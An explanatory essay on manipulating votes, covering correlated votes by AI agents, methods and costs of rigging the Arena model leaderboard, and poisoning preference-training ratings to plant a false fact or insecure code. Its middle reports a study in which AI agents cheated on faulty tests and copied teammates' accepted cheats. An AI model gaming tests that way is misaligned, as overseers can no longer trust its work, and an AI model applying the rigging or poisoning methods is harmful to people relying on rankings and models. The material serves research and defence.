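If one vote has variance *σ*², the average of *n* independent votes has variance *σ*²/*n*. Correlation between the votes raises this to *σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*. The effective number of independent votes is the number that would give an equally reliable average:

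effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.3, 1,000 agents count as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3 voters. Ten of them would count as 2.7 voters, so the other 990 add only about 0.6. However many agents vote, they cannot count as more than 1/*ρ* voters.

The agents don't need to influence one another for this to happen. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that separate answers from one model are correlated because some questions are harder for it than others. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that once the model's average answer to each question is subtracted, the correlation between two answers is between −0.01 and 0.03, or practically zero. Copies of a model share its tendencies on each question but otherwise behave independently.

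The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not how much they affect the ranking. A site that just adds up diggs will count all 1,000. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes the same mismatch when models vote on the answer to a question. A large family of nearly identical models contributes about one vote's worth of information but keeps its full weight in a plain count.

### How alike different models are

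Using a variety of models would help if they made different mistakes, but several studies have found that they often make the same ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, then calculated *ρ* from the models' errors.

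This is similar to Digg, even though a digg has no correct answer, because Rose treated early diggs as a sample for predicting what most readers would like. A voter who often disagrees with most readers is a poor guide to what they would like, and several voters who disagree with them in the same way are not much better than one.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli repeated the test with other sentences and with a task in which the models chose between two explanations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports a similar calculation for models estimating unfamiliar quantities.

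| Source | Task | Votes | *ρ* | Effective votes | Upper limit (1/*ρ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | Comparing other sentences | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Kohli | Choosing an explanation | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Estimating quantities | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

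People's votes overlap too. On the first three tasks, Kohli's effective number for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8, so they were more independent than the models but far from fully independent. The task closest to voting was a further one in which the models chose the better of two answers, and there the nine models had an effective number of only 2.0.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many more models, over 350, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. These rates are not values of *ρ*, so they can't go into the formula, but they also show that models' errors are correlated.

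In Kim and colleagues' study, models from the same company were slightly more alike, and more accurate models were more alike even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but if that pattern has continued, better models will not make the votes more independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

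Different instructions might make agents less alike. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this on competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different strategy, but it did not help. A news site could be different, because the assistants' instructions may reflect their owners' different tastes, such as whether they like football. None of these studies measured agents that vote on behalf of people with different tastes, so 0.3 is a plausible but unestablished value for *ρ* on such a site.

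If *ρ* is anywhere near that high, a manipulator may not need any accounts. They could find a headline that a popular model tends to upvote, and the assistants of people who have never heard of the manipulator would vote for it. Publishers already wrote headlines to please Digg's users, but they had to please many different people.

Correlated votes also make manipulation harder to recognise. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, a summary of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, recommends looking for statistically unlikely agreement. Honest assistants running on the same model would produce such agreement even if nobody coordinated them. A manipulator could hide coordinated voting by having each agent vote at random on everything except the target story, much as Subvert and Profit mixed a paid story with random ones.

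### Do agents collude without being told to?

Digg's top users seem to have started returning one another's votes without any formal agreement. Moltbook's agents show little sign of doing the same. Only 3.3 percent of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, whereas 30 to 60 percent is common in human communities. These interactions were mostly comments and replies, so they are only indirect evidence about votes. The agents also had no memory between sessions, which made it hard to return favours. Agents that remember who has helped them could behave more like Digg's users.

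*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) simulated an influence campaign and found that agents with a common goal worked together without human intervention, and did so more as they learned more about the operation. This suggests that someone running a voting ring would not have to plan every vote. But the simulation does not show that agents without a common goal would form a ring.

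*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether cheating spreads between agents that were not told to cheat. Its 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. For example, the test might expect 7 when the right answer was 8. The rules forbade writing code just to pass the test and required agents to stop and report a task they could not complete properly. In that example, an agent cheated if it made the program return 7.

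When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's code, with each submission marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33 percent cheated. They did so because their instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, not because they had teammates. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

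Seeing another agent cheat successfully had a much larger effect. When a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 percent of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated.

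Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Vaid set up one agent in each network to cheat in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after that to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. Part of this gap may be due to the problems, since a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will tempt its neighbours too. Vaid's experiments that changed only the label on a cheat are clearer evidence that agents respond to what they see.

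The effect of seeing an accepted cheat did not always last. Within one conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

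The results also depended on the model. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and two open ones, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. A site whose voters used a mixture of models might therefore have a copying rate much lower than 94 percent.

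Each of Vaid's agents cheated to get its own code accepted, using a method it could see had worked. None of them voted on anything or could do another agent a favour. Members of a voting ring, by contrast, have to support other people's stories and trust them to return the votes. It is plausible from Vaid's results that agents would copy a trick for promoting their own stories if they could see on the site that it had worked, but the results are not evidence that agents would invent a ring, or join one that didn't benefit them.

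For now, the best-supported concern is that people will tell agents to manipulate votes, because the accounts are cheap and the agents can coordinate. The next is that honest agents will vote alike, since researchers have measured similar errors in many models, though not in votes on a news site. The concern that agents will form voting rings on their own has the least support.

### What carries over

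Digg's discount on votes from connected friends rested on the same idea as the formula for effective votes. Digg could look for similar voters in its friend lists, but a site usually can't see which model is behind an account, so it would have to infer this from the votes. Discounting votes from the same model would also repeat one of Digg's problems, because people whose assistants voted honestly would lose influence for using a popular model, just as honest fans lost influence for having friends.

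Voting by AI agents can change much faster than it did at Digg, where users took weeks or months to change their habits even after the dispute of September 2006. Thousands of agents that share a model or a checklist can all change their voting behavior on the same day. A developer could cause this with a routine update, without knowing that the site exists.

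## Votes that rank AI models

A high rank on a model leaderboard can bring an AI company customers, publicity and investment. The best-known leaderboard, Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was long called Chatbot Arena. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Arena says it has tens of millions of visitors a month. It sells analyses of visitors' feedback to companies whose models it ranks.

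### From votes to scores

A visitor to Arena types a question and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can then vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena's voters, explains that the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The site also chooses which two models appear, so nobody can look up a favourite and vote for it the way fans did on Digg.

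Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the formula gives the chance that the first will beat the second as

*P* = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. Arena rescales the scores to resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64 percent of their comparisons, and a model 10 points ahead should win only 51.4 percent.

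A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. With those scores, the formula predicts each model's actual number of wins. If every pair of models has met equally often, ranking by score therefore gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

### Why votes between other models matter

Suppose a leaderboard has three models, A, B and C, and 100 votes on each pair. A and B get the same number of votes against each other, but B gets slightly more votes against C than A does.

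| | Original votes | After three B–C votes change |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 62–38 | 59–41 |
| A's total wins | 110 | 110 |
| B's total wins | 112 | 109 |
| C's total wins | 78 | 81 |

B is in first place, about five points ahead of A. If three of the people who preferred B to C had chosen C instead, A would be first by about two points, even though no votes on A would have changed.

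A manipulator can't change other people's votes, but four new votes for C over B would put A first. B would then have won 62 of 104 comparisons with C, or 59.6 percent, which is less than A's 60 percent. Three new votes for A over B would also put A first, but on a large leaderboard a manipulator would rarely get the chance to cast them. With 300 models and random pairing, A is paired with B in about one in 45,000 comparisons, while B appears in about one in 150.

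Fleisig and colleagues trace this weakness to the Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With ten candidates, a voter's first choice gets ten points, the second gets nine, and so on. Supporters of one front-runner can therefore lower the other's score by ranking it below candidates who have no chance of winning. Earlier research had shown that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly ranks by the Borda count, so Fleisig and colleagues expected the same tricks to work on leaderboards.

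### False votes, chosen questions and extra models

They tested this on just over 100,000 votes that Arena had published, covering 55 models. They added votes, questions or models to their copy of the data and recalculated the ranking.

In strategic voting, the manipulator controls some of the votes. With up to 10,000 false votes, or about a tenth of the total, the most successful method raised one model by 20 places. It raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places and could bring eight into the top five. A method that needed much less computation raised models by at most 15 places but could bring 15 of them into the top five. Gains of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000 votes.

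In strategic prompting, the manipulator chooses the questions and then votes honestly. The model Reka Core rose 15 places, from 33rd to 18th, when the researchers added comparisons in Hungarian, its best language. This was the largest gain from strategic prompting. Some models moved after as few as 500 added comparisons.

Part of this gain may be luck. Fleisig and colleagues picked each model's best language from those with at least 20 recorded comparisons, then added copies of its comparisons. A model that happened to win most of 20 votes would win most of the copies too. Gains were also larger in languages with fewer comparisons, as one would expect if luck played a part. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because models still rose by up to 14 places when the researchers used broad categories such as mathematics and creativity instead of languages.

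Strategic nomination requires control over which models enter. Suppose someone adds a fourth model, D, to the earlier example. D loses to A 60–40 but beats B 55–45. A now has 170 wins to B's 157, so A moves into first place without any false votes. In the tests, adding up to ten copies of the most helpful model raised one target from 19th to 4th place, but most gains were between one and seven places.

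Nomination and prompting together raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten places under this combined attack, fewer than under strategic voting alone. Changes in rank can also exaggerate changes in score. Models just below a group of models with similar scores were among the easiest to move, because a small gain in score took them past several others.

A developer that releases many models could affect its competitors' ranks without intending to. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole families of related models from the original data, some of the remaining models moved by up to four places. Removing the same number of comparisons at random produced some of this movement, but not all of it.

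### How many votes it takes

Two earlier studies of Arena used about 1.7 million stored votes on 129 models. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed the manipulator votes only when the target model appears. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min and colleagues let the manipulator vote on every comparison, including those between other models, a method they introduced.

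| Study | What the manipulator controls | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Votes on the target | 3,127 votes in about 206,000 comparisons | 5th to 1st place |
| Huang and colleagues | Votes on the target | 381 votes in about 24,000 comparisons | 129th to 125th place |
| Min and colleagues | Votes on any model | 20,000 votes | About 10 places on average |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Votes on any model | Up to 10,000 votes | Up to 20 places |
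| Fleisig and colleagues | Questions | Up to 10,000 comparisons | Up to 15 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Models entered | Up to 10 copies of a model | Up to 15 places |

The attack takes more work than just casting the votes counted in the first two rows. The target appears in only about one comparison in 65, so the manipulator has to start 206,000 conversations to cast 3,127 votes. At one conversation a minute, a person working eight hours a day would need 429 days. A thousand AI agents working at the same speed would need less than three and a half hours, if the site allowed it.

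Votes on the target model can also lower its rank. Huang and colleagues found that 557 hostile votes would move the leading model down to second place. They wrote that moving a model one place in either direction took fewer than 1,000 votes, but their results include exceptions, such as the 1,236 votes needed to move a model from fourth place to third.

Min and colleagues found the ten-place gain in an idealised test, where the manipulator could recognise every model, knew all past votes and how the site chose pairs, and was the only person voting. They then relaxed these assumptions one at a time. The gain fell to between four and six places when the manipulator could not identify the models in half of the comparisons. It was five or six places when the target model never appeared, and eight to ten when other users added 100,000 votes.

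Their most realistic test removed these advantages together, but it used a much smaller leaderboard, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. One of their methods raised four target models by an average of five places, and the other raised them by three. The main tests also started from about 92nd place out of 129, where models are easier to move. Huang and colleagues estimated that low-ranked models needed about 30 percent as many votes as high-ranked ones to climb a few places.

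Arena's live text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied their dataset from a quarter of its original size to twice that size, and found that manipulating the same share of the votes had roughly the same effect each time. The number of false votes needed therefore grew in proportion to the total. If this holds at 5 million votes, raising a model two or three places could take up to 100,000 false votes, and their largest voting attacks would take 500,000.

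That is a long extrapolation, since the live leaderboard is 25 times as large as the largest set they tested. It may also overstate the effort needed. The live leaderboard has about 50 times as many votes as their original data but more than five times as many models, so the average model has only about nine times as many votes, and a new model has even fewer. The results apply more directly to Arena's specialised leaderboards, such as those for code and search, which have roughly 100,000 votes each.

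When the gap between two AI models is small, a few votes can decide which ranks first, even on a large leaderboard. Researchers at MIT and IBM showed this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) by removing votes. In one set of 57,477 votes, removing two changed which model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The researchers deliberately looked for the most influential votes, and a manipulator can't delete votes. But a lead that depends on two votes is practically a tie, and a few added votes could also reverse it. Showing such models as tied would remove much of the reward for a small manipulation.

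### Catching dishonest voters

Before these studies appeared, Arena already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote, looked for suspicious voting patterns and discarded votes if an answer contained the model's name. Huang and colleagues told Arena about their findings in August 2024 and worked with its developers on further protections, including logins and tests to check that voters are human.

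They estimated that without any safeguards, a manipulator would have to spend only about $440, mostly on preparation. If the site ignored repeated questions, the manipulator would need new ones, at about $2.20 each. At that price, the 206,000 conversations needed to move a model from fifth to first place would cost about $450,000. This would deter most individuals, but a large AI company could afford it. A company promoting its own model might also pay much less, because it can recognise its model's answers more easily than an outsider.

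A site can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. In the tests, this caught careless manipulators, but manipulators looked normal if they followed the public ranking on comparisons that didn't involve their target. Huang and colleagues therefore considered publishing slightly wrong scores, so that anyone who copied them would stand out. Larger errors made this work better, but would also give honest readers a less accurate ranking.

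Min and colleagues tried three defences:

- Suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row removed about 80 percent of the gain from an attack that abstained whenever the target was absent.
- Looking for unusual voters worked against some attacks, but manipulators who cast about a fifth of their votes normally mostly escaped detection and kept most of their gain.
- Discarding votes that contradicted the existing ranking reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven at the strictest setting.

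At that setting, the site would ignore any vote against a model that the formula expected to win more than 70 percent of the time. Some of those votes would be honest. If a good model started with a low score by chance, the site would throw out many of the votes that could correct that score. The filter could protect whichever models were already ahead.

None of these defences addresses strategic prompting or nomination, and Fleisig and colleagues knew of no protection against either on existing leaderboards.

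### Has anyone rigged a live leaderboard?

There seems to be no confirmed case of false votes changing a live model leaderboard. All three research teams used stored votes to avoid corrupting the real ranking. Arena said in a note in Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is weak evidence that nobody had tried, because a successful manipulator would have gone unnoticed.

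An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have rigged Arena's ranking and made money by betting on it. Arena's operators replied that their protections would have stopped such an attack. Neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter.

The motive in this claim is at least plausible, because people can bet on these rankings. A bet on whether xAI would have the best model at the end of November 2025 depended on the Arena score at noon Eastern Time on November 30, and its trading volume reached $514,000, according to Struct's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of November*. The security company Castle describes a similar bet for the end of 2026 in *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. A bettor needs no connection to an AI company and only has to keep the false votes in place until the deadline.

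Castle gives a possible precedent from music. In June 2026 a song briefly topped Spotify's daily US chart, and a betting site paid people who had bet that it would. Spotify then removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth. Nobody has proved that a gambler bought the streams, but the case shows that a correction can come too late to affect a bet.

The clearest known problem on Arena involved a developer's choice of model, not false votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had customised to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. They publicly released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, said they would add the ordinary version and changed their policies.

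The people who voted for Meta's customised model may have sincerely preferred its answers. But anyone who chose the ordinary version because of the customised model's score would have got a different model from the one voters had liked, and a search for fake accounts could not have revealed this mismatch.

### Who gets to test more models

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had also tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper argued that a few companies could test several versions of a model, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. It also found that Arena removed fewer closed models than open ones and showed the closed ones more often.

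The best of several scores tends to be too high. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically makes each score about 10 points too high or too low. The best score will then be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so the winner may lead partly because it is a better model. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler case, in which a developer benefits from entering copies of the same model.

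Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said that rules for testing unreleased models had existed since March 2024, and that they would make clear that every developer could test several versions. They also argued that new votes quickly remove the bias, which is largely right if enough people vote. With three new votes for every old one, an error of 20 points would shrink to about five. But the score would still be wrong at release, when it gets the most attention.

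The dispute over how often models appear is harder to settle. The Decoder reported that Google's and OpenAI's models had maximum sampling rates of over 34 percent, and that Arena had deactivated 205 of the 243 models in the study without explanation. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That policy could explain the higher rates without favouritism, but companies whose models appear more often still get more data on what voters like.

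Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* promises a public list of retired models and says that at least a fifth of comparisons will be between publicly available models only. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena labels the scores of unreleased models as preliminary and requires their developers to commit to releasing the models to the public within two weeks of the score. The public list addresses part of the complaint about removed models, but allowing every company to test many versions still favours those that can afford to build them.

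### Changing the formula

Fleisig and colleagues tested a change to the aggregation rule based on elections in Nauru, a Pacific state. Nauru uses a version of the Borda count in which a voter's first choice gets one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point and so on. Ranking a rival below several hopeless candidates still hurts the rival, but places near the bottom of the list differ little in points. Studies of Nauru's elections found that people use the same tricks as in Kiribati, with much less success.

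Leaderboard voters don't rank all the models, so the researchers first ranked them by their results against one another. They then gave a win by the model in place *r* the weight

*w* = (1 − *β*) + *β*/*r*

where *β* sets the strength of the change. If *β* is 0, every win counts fully, as in the ordinary formula. If it is 0.75, a win by the first-placed model still counts fully, but a win by the tenth-placed model counts for only 0.325. They tested how far strategic nomination could raise each model at different settings.

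| *β* | Largest gain | Average of each model's best gain | Pairs of models in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 7.4% |

The last column is derived from the similarity the researchers measured between each new ranking and the original. They preferred a *β* of 0.75, which cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight. But the average gain rose slightly, so this setting limits the most extreme manipulation without making a typical model harder to move. A *β* of 0.5 looks like a reasonable alternative, because it reduced both the largest and the average gain and changed the original order less. The full change, with a *β* of 1, made the average gain much larger.

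The new formula should also weaken some strategic voting, because a false win for a low-ranked model would count for less. Fleisig and colleagues have not shown this, since they tested the formula only against nomination. An honest vote for a little-known model over the leader would also count for less than the same person's vote for the leader.

A simpler defence against nomination is to stop developers from entering many similar models at once. This would not need a new formula, but the site would have to decide how similar two models are allowed to be. Companies also have good reasons to release several sizes or versions of a model.

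Strategic prompting needs a different fix. A site could group the questions by language or subject and give each group a fixed weight, so that thousands of extra questions in Hungarian would not make Hungarian count for more in the ranking. But if Hungarian had the same weight as English, a manipulator could shift the ranking with only enough votes to change the small Hungarian group. Weights based on how people normally use the models would avoid this, but someone could still concentrate on a narrower subject within a group.

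Fleisig and colleagues also propose a formula that would give diminishing weight to similar questions and answers without requiring fixed groups. They have worked out the mathematics but have not tested the formula, which could require a lot of computation on a large leaderboard.

Arena has already adapted the Bradley–Terry model to account for style, so that an AI model can't rise just by writing longer answers. This corrects a bias among honest voters and wasn't meant to stop manipulation. When Min and colleagues attacked a version of the leaderboard that corrected for length, their target models still rose by an average of about four places.

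### What carries over

Arena has no equivalent of the friends network that helped Digg's power users, and a vote there does not recruit other voters. Even when the site shows a leading model more often, the extra comparisons make its score more precise but don't raise it by themselves. A manipulator who relies on false votes must therefore supply all of them, and can't expect a few early votes to attract honest support.

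Arena can also delete any false votes it discovers and recalculate the ranking, whereas Digg could not take back the visitors it had already sent to a promoted story. The correction might still come after customers have chosen a model.

The motive for manipulation carries over from Digg more directly, and AI developers are better placed to act on it than publishers were. Publishers who wanted a story on Digg's front page usually had to persuade or pay its users. An AI developer can try to improve its rank without recruiting any voters, by choosing which models to enter, how many to test and how closely to fit them to voters' tastes. Limits on accounts would not stop this, so a leaderboard also needs rules for the companies it ranks.

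## Votes that train AI models

Some votes change an AI model itself, rather than only its rank on a leaderboard. Developers have used votes on social sites to choose the text a model learns from, and they use people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust how it responds.

### Upvotes as a filter for text

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Most of the text comes from the web, and much of it is worthless. For GPT-2, an early language model, OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the text, collecting only web pages whose links on Reddit had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's points for upvotes. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that this suggested other users had found the page interesting, whether educational or funny. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models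 are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, counted 45 million such links. After they left out the newest ones, removed duplicates and cleaned the text, about 8 million documents remained.

Three points is a much lower threshold than the roughly 43 diggs a story needed in May 2006. Novaknown quotes 2 cents for a Reddit upvote, so three would cost 6 cents. But the reward was also much smaller, because a page that passed the filter became only one of 8 million documents. Outsiders also couldn't have targeted the filter, because OpenAI used no links from after December 2017 and first described the method in February 2019. Digg kept its formula secret, but users could still watch what it promoted and adapt. People could also target a published rule if a developer reused it on new posts.

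Votes can also show which of two answers people prefer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) built 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit. It scored each Stack Exchange answer by this formula, rounded to the nearest whole number:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes)

An answer gained another point if the person who asked the question accepted it. Under this formula, four extra upvotes would raise an answer with three from a score of 2 to 3, but would not change the score of an answer with a thousand. A small voting ring would therefore have had the most influence on obscure questions.

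Early comments on Reddit have more time to collect votes than later ones. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, corrects for this. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the dataset treats a comment as preferred only if it appeared later than the other comment in its pair and still scored higher. This removes the advantage of posting early, but comments can still benefit from loyal friends or bought votes.

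The largest of these collections comes from Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first compared votes from three sites by training a model on 800,000 pairs from each. The model trained on Stack Exchange votes predicted Chatbot Arena visitors' choices 62.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for Quora, another question-and-answer site, and 55.1 percent for Reddit, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The Stack Exchange model also did best on the other four tests. This may be because Stack Exchange users mostly vote for answers that solve a problem, while Reddit users often vote for jokes.

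Wang and colleagues then built about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, trained a model on them, and used it in Alibaba's preference training. They reported gains of 4 to 8 percent on the company's internal tests. Training on more votes made the model better at spotting errors but no better at predicting preferences in matters of taste.

### Are votes still choosing the text?

Some developers now use votes less directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compared ways of selecting training text, trained a small classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 ordinary web pages. About half of the good examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each paired a question with its highest-scoring answer, which needed a vote score of at least 5. The classifier then rated the rest of the text collection, and the project kept the top tenth.

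The voters on one forum thus helped to select pages from across the web. Buying votes for a single answer would have achieved little, because the answer would have been one example among 200,000. A publisher could instead imitate the style of the forum's best answers without buying any votes.

*DataComp-LM* also tried ranking websites with PageRank, the formula Zhu used to score Digg's users. It divided pages into five groups by their site's rank, and no model trained on a single group was better than one trained on a random mixture of all five. A site's PageRank was therefore a poor guide to which text was useful for training.

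Votes also helped select text for the Olmo models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes together with their training data. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's training data was filtered with thresholds of three votes for Stack Exchange questions, five votes for answers, and two stars for projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a successor for which web pages were sorted into 24 topics and then into 20 quality levels within each topic. The quality classifier was still trained partly on the Reddit forum for simple explanations.

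A more recent model relies much less on votes. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection tested the *DataComp-LM* classifier on a small set of documents its researchers had chosen by hand. Given one good document and one bad one, the classifier scored the good one higher only 65 percent of the time. Reflection then had an AI model judge several hundred thousand documents and trained its own classifier on those judgements, which raised the figure to 91 percent. In a separate comparison, models trained on text ranked by the new classifier needed about a quarter less computation to predict general web text equally well. For source code, Reflection used GitHub stars only to help decide which copy of a duplicate file to keep.

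These examples suggest that votes are becoming less important for selecting text, but they come from developers who publish their methods, and others may work differently. Someone who learned what an AI judge rates highly could also manipulate the selection by writing pages to suit it, without persuading or paying any voters.

### How a rating changes a model

Preference training comes after pretraining. A common form has four steps:

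1. A person gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, or picks the better of two answers.
2. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer and gives it a score.
3. The main model writes several answers to a question, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. A penalty keeps the main model from changing too much at once.
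4. The developer releases the adjusted model to its users.

Wang and colleagues describe a reward model that uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as Arena, but it scores answers instead of AI models and keeps the formula's original scale. When someone prefers one of two answers, training raises that answer's score and lowers the other's. The size of this adjustment is proportional to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability the formula gave to that choice, so a more surprising choice has a larger effect. The value of 1 − *P* is 0.5 if the two answers had equal scores, about 0.05 if the preferred answer already led by three points, and about 0.95 if it trailed by three. A dishonest rating often contradicts what the reward model has learned, so it can have more effect than an honest rating that confirms it.

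Some methods train the main model without a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers, while Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes.

With any of these methods, a rating can affect a model's answers to questions that the rater never asked. A model doesn't store a separate answer for each question, so adjusting one answer also changes its answers to similar questions. Developers depend on this because they could never collect ratings for every question. But a falsehood that someone rewards in one conversation can also spread to others.

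### Poisoned ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested whether one ordinary user could spread a falsehood by rewarding the false statement whenever a model randomly picked it over a true one. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and trained it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback.

One of the falsehoods was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in Africa. Before training, the model chose this claim over a correct statement in 5 percent of multiple-choice trials. After training on the poisoned feedback, it did so in 51 percent, or 65 percent if the attacker had also included a question about the animal in the rated conversations. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem.

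The questions had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false claim half the time. At 51 percent, the model had gone from nearly always rejecting the claim to being unable to tell which statement was right. Only the 65 percent result shows a preference for the false claim, and that preference is modest.

The attack did better with some subjects and much worse with others. The fake news in the table was financial headlines, such as reports of a sudden crash in share prices. The insecure code skipped a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers.

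| Poisoned subject | Method | Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | Multiple choice | 5% | 51–65% |
| Fake financial news | KTO | Multiple choice | 34% | 80.7% |
| Insecure code | KTO | Multiple choice | Not given | 53% |
| Insecure code | KTO | Open-ended | Not given | 60% |
| Invented animal or fake news | KTO | Open-ended | Not given | Little effect |
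| Invented animal | DPO | Multiple choice | 5% | 11% |
| Invented animal | DPO | Open-ended | Not given | 5% |

The weak results matter because people usually ask a chatbot open-ended questions. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original kind of answer, even in tests with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues expect more poisoned ratings to close the gap, but half of all feedback is already far more than one person could supply to a popular chatbot.

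Code was the exception. The researchers suggest that making a model favour something it already knows how to do is easier than making it accept a new fact. If so, the most realistic danger may be that votes reinforce a bad habit the model already has, such as leaving out a security check, rather than teach it an invented fact.

The DPO results are much weaker than the KTO results, although Hillel and colleagues describe them as comparable. The 11 percent figure could be either the final rate or the increase, but even an increase of 11 percentage points would be less than a quarter of the smallest increase with KTO. The attack's effectiveness may therefore depend heavily on how a developer trains its models.

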